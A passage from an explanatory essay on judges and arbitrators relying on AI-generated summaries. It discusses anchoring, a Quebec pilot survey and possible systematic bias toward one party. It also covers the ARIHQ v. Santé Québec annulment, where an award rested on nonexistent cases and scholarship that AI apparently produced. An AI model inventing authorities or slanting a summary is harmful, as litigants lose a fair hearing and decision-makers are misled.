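How the judge uses the result matters at least as much. Rodriguez used Merlin's account of curbside voting as a starting point for finding testimony, and clicked through to the transcript when the account seemed shallow. A summary used this way is closer to an index. If it omits a passage, the judge loses some time or, at worst, is left with a gap that a later search may fill. If the judge reads only the summary, whatever it omits plays no part in the decision. The same summary can therefore be clerical help for one judge and part of the judging for another. This difference is hard to police from outside because courts can't easily record how carefully a judge read the file.

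Rodriguez warns that a judge may become anchored to an AI's answer, or accept it because it matches what the judge already believes. A judge who reads the summary first might then look in the filings for what the summary has led them to expect. Reading the filings first would avoid this but would lose most of the time the summary saves. No one knows how strong this effect is in a courtroom.

Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* reports on a pilot project at the Quebec Superior Court, which gave judges purpose-built tools and extensive training. Of the judges who took part, 84% found AI compatible with their function. That suggests they found the tools useful and didn't feel they were surrendering responsibility. The figure doesn't measure whether the tools kept both sides' arguments, which a judge who had relied on a summary would find hard to tell.

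The comparison with law clerks has another weakness, because different clerks have different blind spots and each works for one judge or one court. If hundreds of judges use the same model, any systematic bias towards claimants, or towards whoever files more, will recur in all their cases. But a court can do something with a model that it can't do with a clerk: test it on a thousand old files before using it, swap the parties' labels and the order of the documents, and correct any bias it finds. This advantage is only theoretical until courts or vendors run such tests and publish the results.

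### An award built on invented authorities

In April 2026 a Quebec court decided *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a case in which an arbitrator had not checked AI output at all. The dispute was over roughly 1.2 million Canadian dollars in retroactive payments to a company that housed adults in care. An agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The notice came nearly three years after the disagreement arose, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

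The claimants asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, partly because they believed AI had written it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court found that the arbitrator had relied on court decisions and legal scholarship that did not exist, and that these sources were central to his reasoning. It held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a reasoned decision from that person, and that by failing to verify the sources, he had in effect handed his task to someone or something else. The court set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

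According to Wolters Kluwer, this is apparently the first case in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. The court itself, however, treated the invented references only as a sign of the "possible" use of AI, according to the University of Ottawa. It also said that using AI or citing a wrong source doesn't automatically invalidate an award. The breach of procedure has to be serious enough to undermine the process, and minor errors that don't affect the result are not enough.

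The case is a strong warning against delegating without checking, but it provides little evidence about slanted summaries. Nobody argued that the arbitrator had misdescribed the claimants' case or left out their best answer. Invented authorities are also unusually easy to prove, because a lawyer can look up the citation, find nothing and show the judge. If an award relied on an AI summary that omitted the owner's email, every source in it would be real, and she would have to persuade a court that the arbitrator had overlooked the email rather than found it unconvincing.

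The owner would probably have an even harder time after an AI Arbitrator case. The Quebec court reasoned in part that parties expect the person they chose to decide personally. Under the association's rules, the AI system picks the human arbitrator, and the parties agree in advance to its preliminary decision. They also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness about the case. An American court would apply different law and might still step in if the human had merely signed the draft. But the owner would need evidence of that, and she never saw the analysis or the draft that might contain it.
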